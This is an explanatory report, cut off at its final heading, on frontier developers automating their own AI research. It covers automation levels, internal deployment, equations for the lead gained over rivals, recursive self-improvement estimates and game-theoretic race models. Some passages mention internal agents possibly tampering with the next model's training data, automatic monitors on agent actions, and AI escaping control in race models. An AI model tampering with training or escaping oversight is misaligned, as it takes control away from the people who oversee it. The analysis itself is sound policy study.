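# Competitive incentives for developers to automate their own AI research

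## What it means for a company to use its own AI to build better AI

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models that are at or near the most capable level of the day. They sell access to their models, and their own staff also use them, some for office chores and many for AI research. Research automation means that AI takes over, in part or in full, AI research and engineering work that people did before. For example, a researcher might have the newest model write the code for an experiment that will improve the next one. Internal use, or internal deployment, is a wider term for anything a developer does with its own model inside the company, whether or not customers ever get that model.

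The idea of using AI to build better AI is older than today's AI companies. In 1964 the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than people would bring on an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which quotes Good, reports on a closed-door workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 for people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. The participants disagreed widely about whether such an explosion is likely, but there was little dispute that the leading companies already use their best models to help build better ones, and that their researchers often start working with a new model before the public can.

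### How developers build a frontier model

The work begins with pretraining. Engineers gather a large body of text, code and other data, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts each next piece of that data well. Pretraining a large model uses thousands of specialised chips, and mistakes are expensive, so researchers test ideas on small models first and scale up the ones that work.

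The model then goes through further training, much of it reinforcement learning. It attempts tasks in artificial settings called environments, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely. Testers then measure what the model can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into computer systems, and check how well its safeguards work. The company may then release the model to customers or the public.

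The real work is less orderly than that sequence. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, lists more than sixty tasks that AI researchers do, in six categories. The list is modelled on the American database of occupations and their tasks. One category includes monitoring training runs and fixing those that go wrong, maintaining the chip clusters, and keeping the service for customers running. Epoch AI considered sorting the tasks by stage of training but decided against it, partly because some tasks, such as writing experiment code, occur in every stage.

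### Where AI already does the work

Coding is the most automated part of AI research so far. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of newly merged code in May. It also describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time on the running jobs, found the obscure debugging flag behind the crash, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic would have expected this to take two to three days. Anthropic chose the example, and it does not show how often such handovers fail.

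AI also supplies material for training. One company employee at the Georgetown workshop described using internal tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments for future models, far more than he could have built alone. Developers also use language models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade answers that people would once have had to read.

AI's ability to analyse results and propose ideas is less settled. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which a group of Claude agents (copies of the model that act on their own over many steps) worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed and tested hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over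 cleanly to production-scale models. Anthropic says Claude still falls well short of skilled people at choosing goals.

Toner and colleagues arrange the same work as a ladder, with software and hardware engineering at the bottom, followed by conducting experiments, generating ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how close AI is to doing that work.

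### Assistance, delegation and full automation

Epoch AI rates AI use on each task from 0 to 5, since "using AI" can mean anything from looking up a command with a chatbot to handing an agent a whole project. At levels 1 and 2, AI assists. It is an occasional convenience at 1, and at 2 it speeds up parts of a task while a person leads the work and reviews everything. Delegation begins at 3, where AI does large chunks of the task under close direction and a person makes the decisions and combines the results. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. Level 5 is full automation, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

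Anthropic has applied this scale to itself, using Slack messages and other internal records. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the resulting index put 26 percent of the company's AI research and development at level 4 and none at level 5 in August 2026. The level 4 share had been less than 1 percent in February.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones. The loop is full when it needs no people. Anthropic uses the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor autonomously, and its essay says "we are not there yet". Partial loops also matter. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised one of Anthropic's risk reports for not considering that research could accelerate substantially before anyone has fully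 automated it.

*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D* uses the factor by which AI speeds up research labour, which a scale based on who does the task doesn't measure. This factor is different from the pace at which models improve. If engineers write code three times as fast but their experiments still have to wait for chips, models may improve only a little faster.

### One new model, two paths

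After training a model, a developer still has a lot of work to do before releasing it. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel lists building classifiers to catch dangerous requests, designing the interface, arranging secure deployment with outside cloud providers, dealing with lawyers and communications staff, and training the model further in skills that customers want. He says a research loop inside Anthropic does not require Claude to be good at designing PowerPoint slides.

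To use the model internally, the company gives its staff access and assigns it some chips.

| What stands in the way | Release to customers | Internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Customers must prefer the model to rival models at its price | None; the company's own staff and agents are the users |
| Product safety review | Misuse filters, monitoring and secure deployment, all before launch | Whatever checks the company sets for itself |
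| Public scrutiny | Users, journalists and outside researchers can try the model and report faults | Outsiders know mainly what the company publishes |
| Regulators | Rules on risk assessment and disclosure mostly have released models in view | Partial coverage, with unclear lines between research and deployment |
| Rivals | Can buy access, compare and respond | Cannot try the model or see how much research it does |
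| Earliest start | When the launch work is finished | When training ends, or after a delay the company chooses |

Anthropic's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview before the company announced it. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams about how much more they produced with the model. It unveiled the model the following month but declined to release it publicly, judging it too good at finding software vulnerabilities, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Elon Musk, who runs a rival developer, said in September that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

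Internal use is subject to some checks, but the company designs and runs them and can change them. Anthropic said publicly in September that an automatic monitor examines every action of its internal agents before the action takes effect. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports his reasoning that even a short delay keeps a new model from starting work on the next generation immediately, as it otherwise would.

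Outsiders have paid more attention to the release of AI models than to companies' internal use of them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic had long advocated risk assessment rules for "commercially released models". *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 report from Apollo Research that predates the measures of 2026, found that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) places internal use "upstream" of release, because what a company does with its models in private determines which products exist later, and how soon.

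One argument for the lighter treatment is that employees are fewer than customers and known to the company, so a filter against would-be bomb-makers is less necessary for internal use. Patel counters that misuse by strangers is the smaller worry. If a company cannot trust its monitors to catch a model helping a customer with a weapon, he argues, it cannot trust them to catch agents that tamper with the next model's training data. His argument is persuasive about monitoring but weaker about the rest of the launch work, since a cloud contract or a slide-making skill does not make the research loop safer.

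### Research and customers need the same chips

Chips running research agents cannot serve paying customers at the same time, so unless a developer has chips to spare, more internal use means fewer sales now or a larger hardware bill. According to Anthropic's essay, running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still uses computing power. Its agents' project on supervision used about 800 hours of agent time and roughly $18,000 of computing, or about $22 an hour. That is cheap compared with a researcher's salary, but Mint reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. Safety research uses the same supply of computing power, and got about 6 percent of the share for AI research and development in a sample week of July.

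Sales also pay for the chips, which limits how many of them most companies can shift from serving customers to research. Patel thinks this limit will loosen for whichever company leads. He expects the downsides of releasing its best models to grow and the benefits to shrink, because it stands to earn far more by reaching superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) first than by selling somewhat more of what it has today.

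### The central claim and what it depends on

Proponents' strongest claim is that a developer's largest available advantage over its rivals comes from having its newest model build the next one, and that the developer needs nobody's approval to do this. 80,000 Hours (2026), an organisation that gives career advice on pressing global problems, illustrates what this would mean for a company that pauses. If OpenAI pauses for a month today, its competitors get about a month ahead. If thousands of copies of Anthropic's AI could do all the work of AI research around the clock, OpenAI's pause might give Anthropic several months of progress. Toner and colleagues expect competitive pressure to push companies to automate as rapidly as they can, even if the developers dislike the effects.

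For this to be right, AI help has to make models improve faster, not just help engineers write more code. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that the growth in AI-written code points to a helpful technology rather than "a great leap". METR's November 2026 finding that Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast with AI help as without it is evidence against his view.

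The gains also have to compound, or at least not run out. The workshop report describes several possibilities. Automation might lead to explosive progress, or it might fizzle because each improvement demands more than the last one gave. Progress might stay limited by the tasks that AI cannot do (Amdahl's law), or people might keep finding new kinds of work that only they can do. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* names three possible brakes (diminishing returns to new software ideas, the need to retrain models from scratch, and the computing power that experiments require) and judges none of them decisive. The example of the lost month assumes a rival with AI that does *all* the research, and Anthropic's own index put none of the company's work at that level in August.

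The company also has to keep its advantage. If rivals can copy a method from a publication, hire the people who know it, or learn from the released model, the company's faster research speeds up its rivals too, and its lead stays modest. The remaining lead must be worth more than the sales and chips the company gave up for it.

The part about approval depends on whether laws, investors, employees and the company's own promises constrain it in practice. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, quotes the risk section of Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, which warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Companies also hold back more readily if they can see others doing so. The same post rightly notes that when Anthropic announced it had postponed its next pretraining run from November to January,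 nobody outside the company had seen the original date, and nobody outside will see the day the run begins.

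## How a faster research process turns into a lead over rivals

Suppose two developers have equally good models, but only the first uses its model for much of its research. How large a lead it gets, and whether the lead lasts, depends on how fast it pulls ahead and how fast its discoveries spread to the second.

### A simple model of the lead

A short equation shows how these two forces balance. Its numbers are invented for illustration. Let L be the lead, meaning the number of months the second company would need, at its ordinary pace, to get to where the first one is today. Let m be the first company's research speed-up, here in capability progress. If m is 2, the company makes two months' worth of progress every month while its rival makes one. Let f be the share of the lead that the rival recovers each month through copying, hiring and published work. Then

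dL/dt = (m − 1) − fL

Suppose one company makes research progress m = 2 times as fast as its rival, and the rival closes a fraction f = 0.25 of the gap each month. The first company gains one extra month of progress every month. When it is one month ahead, the rival wins back a quarter of a month, so the lead still grows. When it is four months ahead, the rival wins back a full month and the lead stops growing. In general, the lead settles at (m − 1)/f months. Starting from zero, it reaches about 2.1 months after a quarter of a year, 3.1 after half a year and 3.8 after a year. If the first company then lost its extra speed, the lead would halve roughly every 2.8 months.

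At the four-month mark, the first company still works twice as fast as it used to, but the rival now moves just as quickly, because each month it makes one month of progress itself and gains another from the leader. Amodei describes the same effect when he writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

The m in the equation compares a company with its rivals, not with its own past. If the second company also automates and reaches a speed-up of 1.8, the first gains only 0.2 months each month and its lead settles at 0.8 months. METR found in November that Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast with AI help, but this doesn't mean that m is 2 against OpenAI or Google DeepMind, because they also use their own models for research.

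So far a bigger lead brings no extra speed. But a company that is further ahead has a better model doing its research, which should make it faster still. To include this, add a term aL, where a is the extra speed that each month of lead brings:

dL/dt = (m − 1) + aL − fL

If a is smaller than f, the lead still settles, now at (m − 1)/(f − a). If a is larger than f, each month of lead brings in more than it leaks, and the lead grows faster and faster. With m = 2 and f = 0.25 as before:

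| Feedback a | Lead after 12 months | Lead after 24 months | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 months | 4.0 months | Settles at 4 |
| 0.15 | 7.0 months | 9.1 months | Settles at 10 |
| 0.25 | 12 months | 24 months | Grows by one month every month |
| 0.35 | 23 months | 100 months | Grows ever faster |

No real company would keep the same a for two years, so the 100 is not a forecast. But the table shows how much the outcome depends on a modest difference between two numbers that nobody has measured directly.

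### How fast rivals catch up

Published gaps between developers give some idea of f. The leading closed developers, which sell access to their models but don't let anyone download them, have similar scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score for many benchmarks. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scores 155.3, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scores 155.9. Google DeepMind followed two weeks later with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 156.6. The margins of error are several points wide, so the order of the three is unclear. Meta reached 155.1 in April. The gaps are sometimes wider. Anthropic didn't match the score of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in early August 2025, until late November.

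Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are further behind. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its composite index, up from three months and about 7 points. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses a different composite index and finds that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, matched the score that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored nine points higher than GLM-5.2.

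These estimates of the lag are probably too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of spatial reasoning with photos of half-built IKEA furniture. The lag may be longer for dangerous skills. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Amodei said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese developer Moonshot released a model that rivaled Anthropic's and OpenAI's best on key benchmarks, though those benchmarks did not test the same skills.

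A settled lead depends on the ratio (m − 1)/f, so the gap alone doesn't determine f. A steady four-month lead fits a leader twice as fast as its followers (m = 2) with f = 0.25, but it also fits a leader only 20 percent faster (m = 1.2) with f = 0.05. If the second leader's m then rose to 2, its lead would grow toward twenty months.

Changes in the lag over time help distinguish these cases. If f were 0.05 and the leaders had suddenly become twice as fast, the lag would have grown by about 0.8 months every month. Epoch AI's two averages are only one month apart, even though the leading companies automated far more of their research in 2026. This is weak evidence of fast leakage, because the followers also use AI help, which hides part of the effect.

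Followers also stay close on much smaller budgets. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as Zhipu and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, combined. Yet Zhipu trails by only months. One reason may be distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital argues in *America's Open-Model Paradox* that distillation shortens the expensive last stretch between a strong model and a near-frontier one. The firm expects tougher enforcement to slow the practice but not end it.

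All of these gaps are between released models. Distillation requires access to the model, so a developer that keeps its newest model for internal use prevents rivals from distilling it while keeping the research benefit. Rivals can still hire its staff and read its papers, but departing employees can bring ideas with them and not the model. If secrecy cut f from 0.25 to 0.1, the lead in the first example would settle at ten months instead of four. Outsiders could not measure that lead, so released models may make the field look closer than it is.

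### Whether a lead speeds up research

The size of a depends on how much a better model helps to build the next one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the strength of this loop for AI progress in general. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. They ask when this would keep speeding up progress even if staff and chips stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In their simplest version, it happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

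- The return to research, which is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power a given level of ability requires) has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, so they set this at 1.
- The extra research effort that comes from a more capable model.
- The extra capability that comes from better algorithms. They put this at 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch's index.

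Since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, the second number has to be at least 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must bring at least 15 percent more research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual return is about 9 percent more productivity for each point a model's score rises. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not shown a clear benefit from AI coding tools. A little over a year later, Anthropic staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 percent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high, so the true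 return would be lower. But they also think the return is rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

These figures give a rough estimate of a. OpenAI's scores rose by about one point a month between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so a one-month lead is worth about one point, or 9 percent more research effort. If progress sped up by the same proportion, a would be about 0.09. With m = 2 and f = 0.25, the lead would settle at a little over six months instead of four. With f = 0.05, it would grow without limit. The estimate is too high in one respect, because the leader has already found the easier improvements, and too low in another, because 9 percent of a doubled pace is a bigger gain.

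Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, look at a later stage, when AI can do all the work of AI research. Their main measure is r, the number of times AI software doubles in ability each time the total research effort behind it doubles. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Tom Davidson explained the idea with an imaginary AI researcher that writes three papers in three months. The papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can now run two copies. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies finish in two months, and progress speeds up even though discoveries are getting harder (r is above 1). If it takes eight papers, they need four months and progress slows (r is below 1).

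Central estimates of r from past data vary by field: 1.4 for image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, and 3.5 for a type of logic puzzle solver. Eth and Davidson add an allowance for improvements that these data miss and guess that r is now between 1 and 4. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2, because computing power was also growing in the past and may have caused some of the improvement in software. They put the chance of a software explosion at 30 to 60 percent if hardware stayed fixed and people did not intervene.

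The value of r strongly affects how large a lead a company can gain by automating its research first. Suppose that software quality first doubles one month after full automation. With r = 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If a rival reached full automation about ten weeks after the leader, the leader's software would be 32 times as good as the rival's, unless the rival had copied some of the gains. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the last (41 days, then 55), and the same delay would produce a fourfold gap.

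The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The return to research in the first and r in the second are roughly the same quantity. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1. If it were 2, the top of Eth and Davidson's reduced range, the required gain per point would fall from 15 percent to just under 8, and the estimated 9 percent would be enough. If it were 0.5, the required gain would rise to about 31 percent. Better measurements of this number could resolve much of the disagreement.

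Neither calculation includes leakage between companies. A company could meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration and still have a small lead if its rivals copied fast enough to accelerate with it. If leakage is slow, even weak feedback can produce a growing lead. Cunningham and colleagues warn that companies that differ only slightly in technical skill could end up with very different capabilities.

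### Compared with revenue, chips, data, staff and customers

Developers have other advantages, and research automation works partly by making those advantages more productive.

| Advantage | What it contributes to progress | How rivals reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Pays for chips and staff | Cheaper models draw customers away; investors can fund a rival that sells less |
| Computing power | More experiments, more research agents, bigger training runs | Buying chips and building data centers, which takes time |
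| Data | Better training, especially after pretraining | Distillation, or buying from the same suppliers |
| Talent | Ideas, and the judgement to choose between them | Hiring |
| Distribution (an established route to customers) | Revenue and information about how people use the model | Lower prices and better products |
| Research automation | More research from the same staff and chips | Hiring, published work, distillation, and automating their own research |

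Revenue creates its own feedback loop, in which better models earn more money, the money buys more chips, and more chips produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is already running inside individual AI companies, but they expect it to be slower than the loop through algorithms. A company has to sell the model, raise money and wait for a data center, whereas it can use a better training method as soon as someone has tested it. The revenue loop also requires the company to release its models, because it depends on customers.

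Computing power is the hardest advantage to copy, and research automation depends on it. If two companies had the same model and methods, but one could run ten times as many agents and experiments, that company would get a larger speed-up. Automation may therefore widen the gap that chips already create. It may also make talent less of an advantage. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If agents did most of the researchers' work, some of the money now spent on salaries could go to chips, and a company with few researchers but many chips could compete more easily. Skilled people would still matter for choosing what to work on.

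Some apparent improvements in algorithms may really be improvements in data, including the artificial tasks developers use for reinforcement learning. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could help build more of those tasks, in which case automation would also increase a developer's data advantage. But a rival that distills the finished model gets part of that benefit without producing the data itself.

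### When scarce chips go to research

A developer short of chips has to decide whether the next batch should serve customers or do research. In the lead model, suppose that moving some chips from customers to research raises m from 2.0 to 2.1. The lead eventually becomes 0.4 months longer if f is 0.25 and two months longer if f is 0.05, so the same chips add five times as much lead when rivals learn more slowly. The company has to keep the chips on research, and keep giving up the sales they would have supported, because the extra lead fades if they go back to customers.

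Favoring research over current sales looks better when the company expects its lead to compound, when it can keep its methods secret, when rivals would soon match the product anyway, or when investors will cover the lost sales. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment rather than current revenue. Such a company can afford to sell less today if its investors believe the research will pay off.

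A developer can take some of the chips for research agents from elsewhere in its research budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing power used to run its own models as internal coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months. This shift happened within research, so it does not show that OpenAI took chips from customers. Experiments use far more computing power than these tools. The same paper estimates that in 2024 only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing power went to the final training runs of its models, and most of the rest went to experiments. Developers may therefore first run new research agents on chips taken from experiments, and only later on chips that serve customers.

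A developer has more reason to give chips to customers instead of its research agents when the agents can't do much with more chips. If they already produce more ideas than the company can test, running more agents only adds to the queue, although using the chips for experiments may still help. The case for customers is also stronger when sales pay for the next data center. A company that gives up a dollar of revenue today may lose more than a dollar's worth of chips next year, because investors consider revenue growth when deciding how much to invest.

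Competition from open models could lead a developer to use more of its chips for either its products or its research. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can now do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that for many routine tasks cheaper models are fast enough and can cost up to 50 times less. A developer might try to keep its customers with better service and lower prices, which uses chips. Or it might conclude that its products will lose their edge quickly and that research is a better use of those chips.

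### Reasons to expect a smaller advantage

Davidson considers the need for experiments the strongest of the possible brakes on automated research. He describes an extreme version of the argument, in which no amount of AI labor could more than double or triple the pace of progress. If m could not exceed 3 and f were 0.25, the lead would settle at eight months at most, before any feedback.

Eth and Davidson think there are ways around the limits on computing power. As algorithms become more efficient, each experiment needs less of it. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, which suggests small experiments can replace some large ones. AI researchers could also stop bad experiments early, or concentrate on prompting and other methods that need little computing. These approaches are plausible, but nobody has tried them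 with fully automated research, and Eth and Davidson call the question open.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones. Some better algorithms may only be useful with more computing power. A company that automated its research but couldn't get more chips might discover methods it couldn't fully use, and a rival with more chips could overtake it by copying those methods.

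Training time is another limit. If the first training run after full automation takes two months and each later run takes 90 percent as long as the one before, an endless series of runs would take 20 months. If each takes 75 percent as long, the total is eight months. Eth and Davidson conclude that retraining would probably delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. But a delay of several months would give the leading company's rivals time to hire and copy.

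Automation may also speed up only part of the work. Some of the easiest tasks for AI have a clear score, such as making code run faster, but these can leave little room for improvement. Code that already uses a chip at half of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress is fast until the parts AI can't improve hold back the rest. They also think AI could speed up progress in work that is easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, well before it speeds up progress in broader abilities. A company could then have a large lead on research benchmarks but a small one in the products people pay for.

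Keeping a research model private would be a problem for investors who want sales. A company that has spent a year putting chips into research has to show them results, and a model that outsiders can't use is hard to value. The company could release the model to prove its worth, but rivals could then study and distill it. Otherwise, investors would have to trust the company's own account of a lead they couldn't check. Outside investment makes it easier to choose research over customers, but the company may need to sell to customers again to keep the investment coming.

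## Why holding back alone is hard: what models of races show

A developer that expects to gain a lead by automating its research could still limit internal use, for example by keeping its newest model out of research until testers have finished testing it. It would fall behind unless its rivals set the same limit. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps work out when holding back makes sense anyway.

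### Two games with the same four outcomes

Suppose two developers each choose either to limit the use of their new models for research or to race without limits. By convention, a developer's payoff is R if both limit use, P if both race, T if it races while its rival limits use, and S if it limits use while its rival races.

In a prisoner's dilemma (T > R > P > S), each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would have preferred that both limit. In a stag hunt (R > T > P > S), named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone, each developer wants to limit if the other limits and to race if the other races. Both limiting and both racing are stable, because neither developer gains by changing course alone, so the two can get stuck racing even though both would be better off limiting.

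*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, derives both games from one small model of a race to superintelligence. If nobody races, everyone gets 0. A lone racer wins, and two racers each have an even chance. The winner's AI then escapes control with probability p, which costs both sides D (doom). Otherwise the winner gets W and the loser gets L. This gives:

- R = 0
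- T = (1 − p)W + pD
- P = (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD
- S = (1 − p)L + pD

Now apply this to two developers deciding whether to limit research automation, with W = 10, L = −10 and D = −90 as example values:

| What the developers do | Payoff if p = 5% | Payoff if p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both limit (R) | 0 | 0 |
| Only the rival limits (T) | 5 | −10 |
| Neither limits (P) | −4.5 | −18 |
| Only this developer limits (S) | −14 | −26 |

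The race is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of doom is 5 percent and a stag hunt when it is 20 percent. The switch comes where T equals 0, which here means a 10 percent chance of doom. It would come at 50 percent if doom were only as bad as winning is good, and at 1 percent if doom were 99 times as bad. The loser's payoff does not affect the switching point, so fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

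Fear of losing does affect how much the developers must trust each other. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, compare the expected value of cooperating with that of defecting, given how likely the other side is to cooperate. With the payoffs in the right-hand column, a developer should limit if it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to do so. If p is 12 percent, just past the switching point, that threshold rises to about 81 percent.

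The LessWrong model also assumes that everyone's AI is equally dangerous, but a developer may trust its own work more than its rival's. Amodei writes that with the right choices companies can make the risks "very small". Suppose each developer puts the chance of doom at 2 percent if it wins and 20 percent if its rival does. Then T is 8, P is −9 and S is −26. This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though the average of the two risks is 11 percent, above the switching point. If only one developer thinks this way and the other faces a stag hunt, both will still race, because the other's best reply to a rival that will race is to race as well.

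People who expect little danger may be in a third game, deadlock, in which racing together is better than holding back together. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs of this kind for each round (T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1, S = 0.6). Over the whole race, two players who always choose the safe option expect 59 points each. Two who always choose the unsafe option expect 68 each, before accounting for the chance that they lose everything along the way. If that chance is above about 13 percent, both would do better playing safe throughout, even though the unsafe option gives more points in every round.

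Company leaders' public statements sound more like a stag hunt. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would back a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin writes that the companies see "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which neither wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. But in a true prisoner's dilemma assurance doesn't help, because a company that knows its rival will hold back still does best by racing. Either the companies are in a stag hunt, or their leaders wouldn't hold back as they say they would if a rival stopped.

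The LessWrong post notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more. Those figures are about AI in general, but a developer's decision to hold back depends more on how much danger it thinks its own unrestricted research automation would add. A chief executive could be very worried about AI and still think the company's internal agents are safe enough.

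### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets teams choose how much safety to give up, whereas the two games treat restraint as all or nothing. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and a maximum μ equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins.

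The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster leaves everyone with 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger the maximum capability μ, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, a team gains little by dropping all precautions. When μ is close to 0, the race depends on precautions, and the only equilibrium is to take none.

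Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three states of knowledge.

**If no team knows any team's capability, including its own,** all teams choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But it loses ε/n in expected payoff, because the wins it would have had anyway are now less safe. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). If that exceeds 1, teams choose full safety.

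**When each team knows only its own capability**, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1. Less capable teams therefore take more risk.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety level s depends on Δ, its lead over the second team. The second team could overtake it only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. If the leader sets s = Δ/e, the second team gains nothing by doing this, because its remaining chance of success would be worth no more to it than letting the leader win. A leader with a small lead therefore takes few precautions.

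The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is then 3 percent with two teams and about 1 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others. The most surprising result is that the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge if skill matters little and enmity is low. With two teams, μ = 1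 and e = 0.5, the risk is 42 percent when all capabilities are public and 56 percent when each team knows only its own.

How much of this applies to internal use depends on the assumptions. The trade-off between safety and speed fits well, since a company that delays internal use of a new model, or spends computing power on checking its agents, gives up some research progress. In the model, a leader in a near tie takes almost no precautions, which is worrying because the best released models of the leading developers score very similarly on Epoch AI's index.

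The model fits less well in other places. It holds each team's capability fixed during the race, but a company that lifts its limits on internal use gets better at research, so cutting safety could gain it far more than one point of score for each point of safety. The model therefore probably understates the temptation to cut safety. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk in the model, whereas a company in third place can have an accident with its own research agents. The model also has a single finish line, but Askell and colleagues point out that AI development might be a perpetual race to stay ahead, with no final prize. In such a race rivals can respond to each other, which changes the effect of information.

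### Repeated play and hidden breaches

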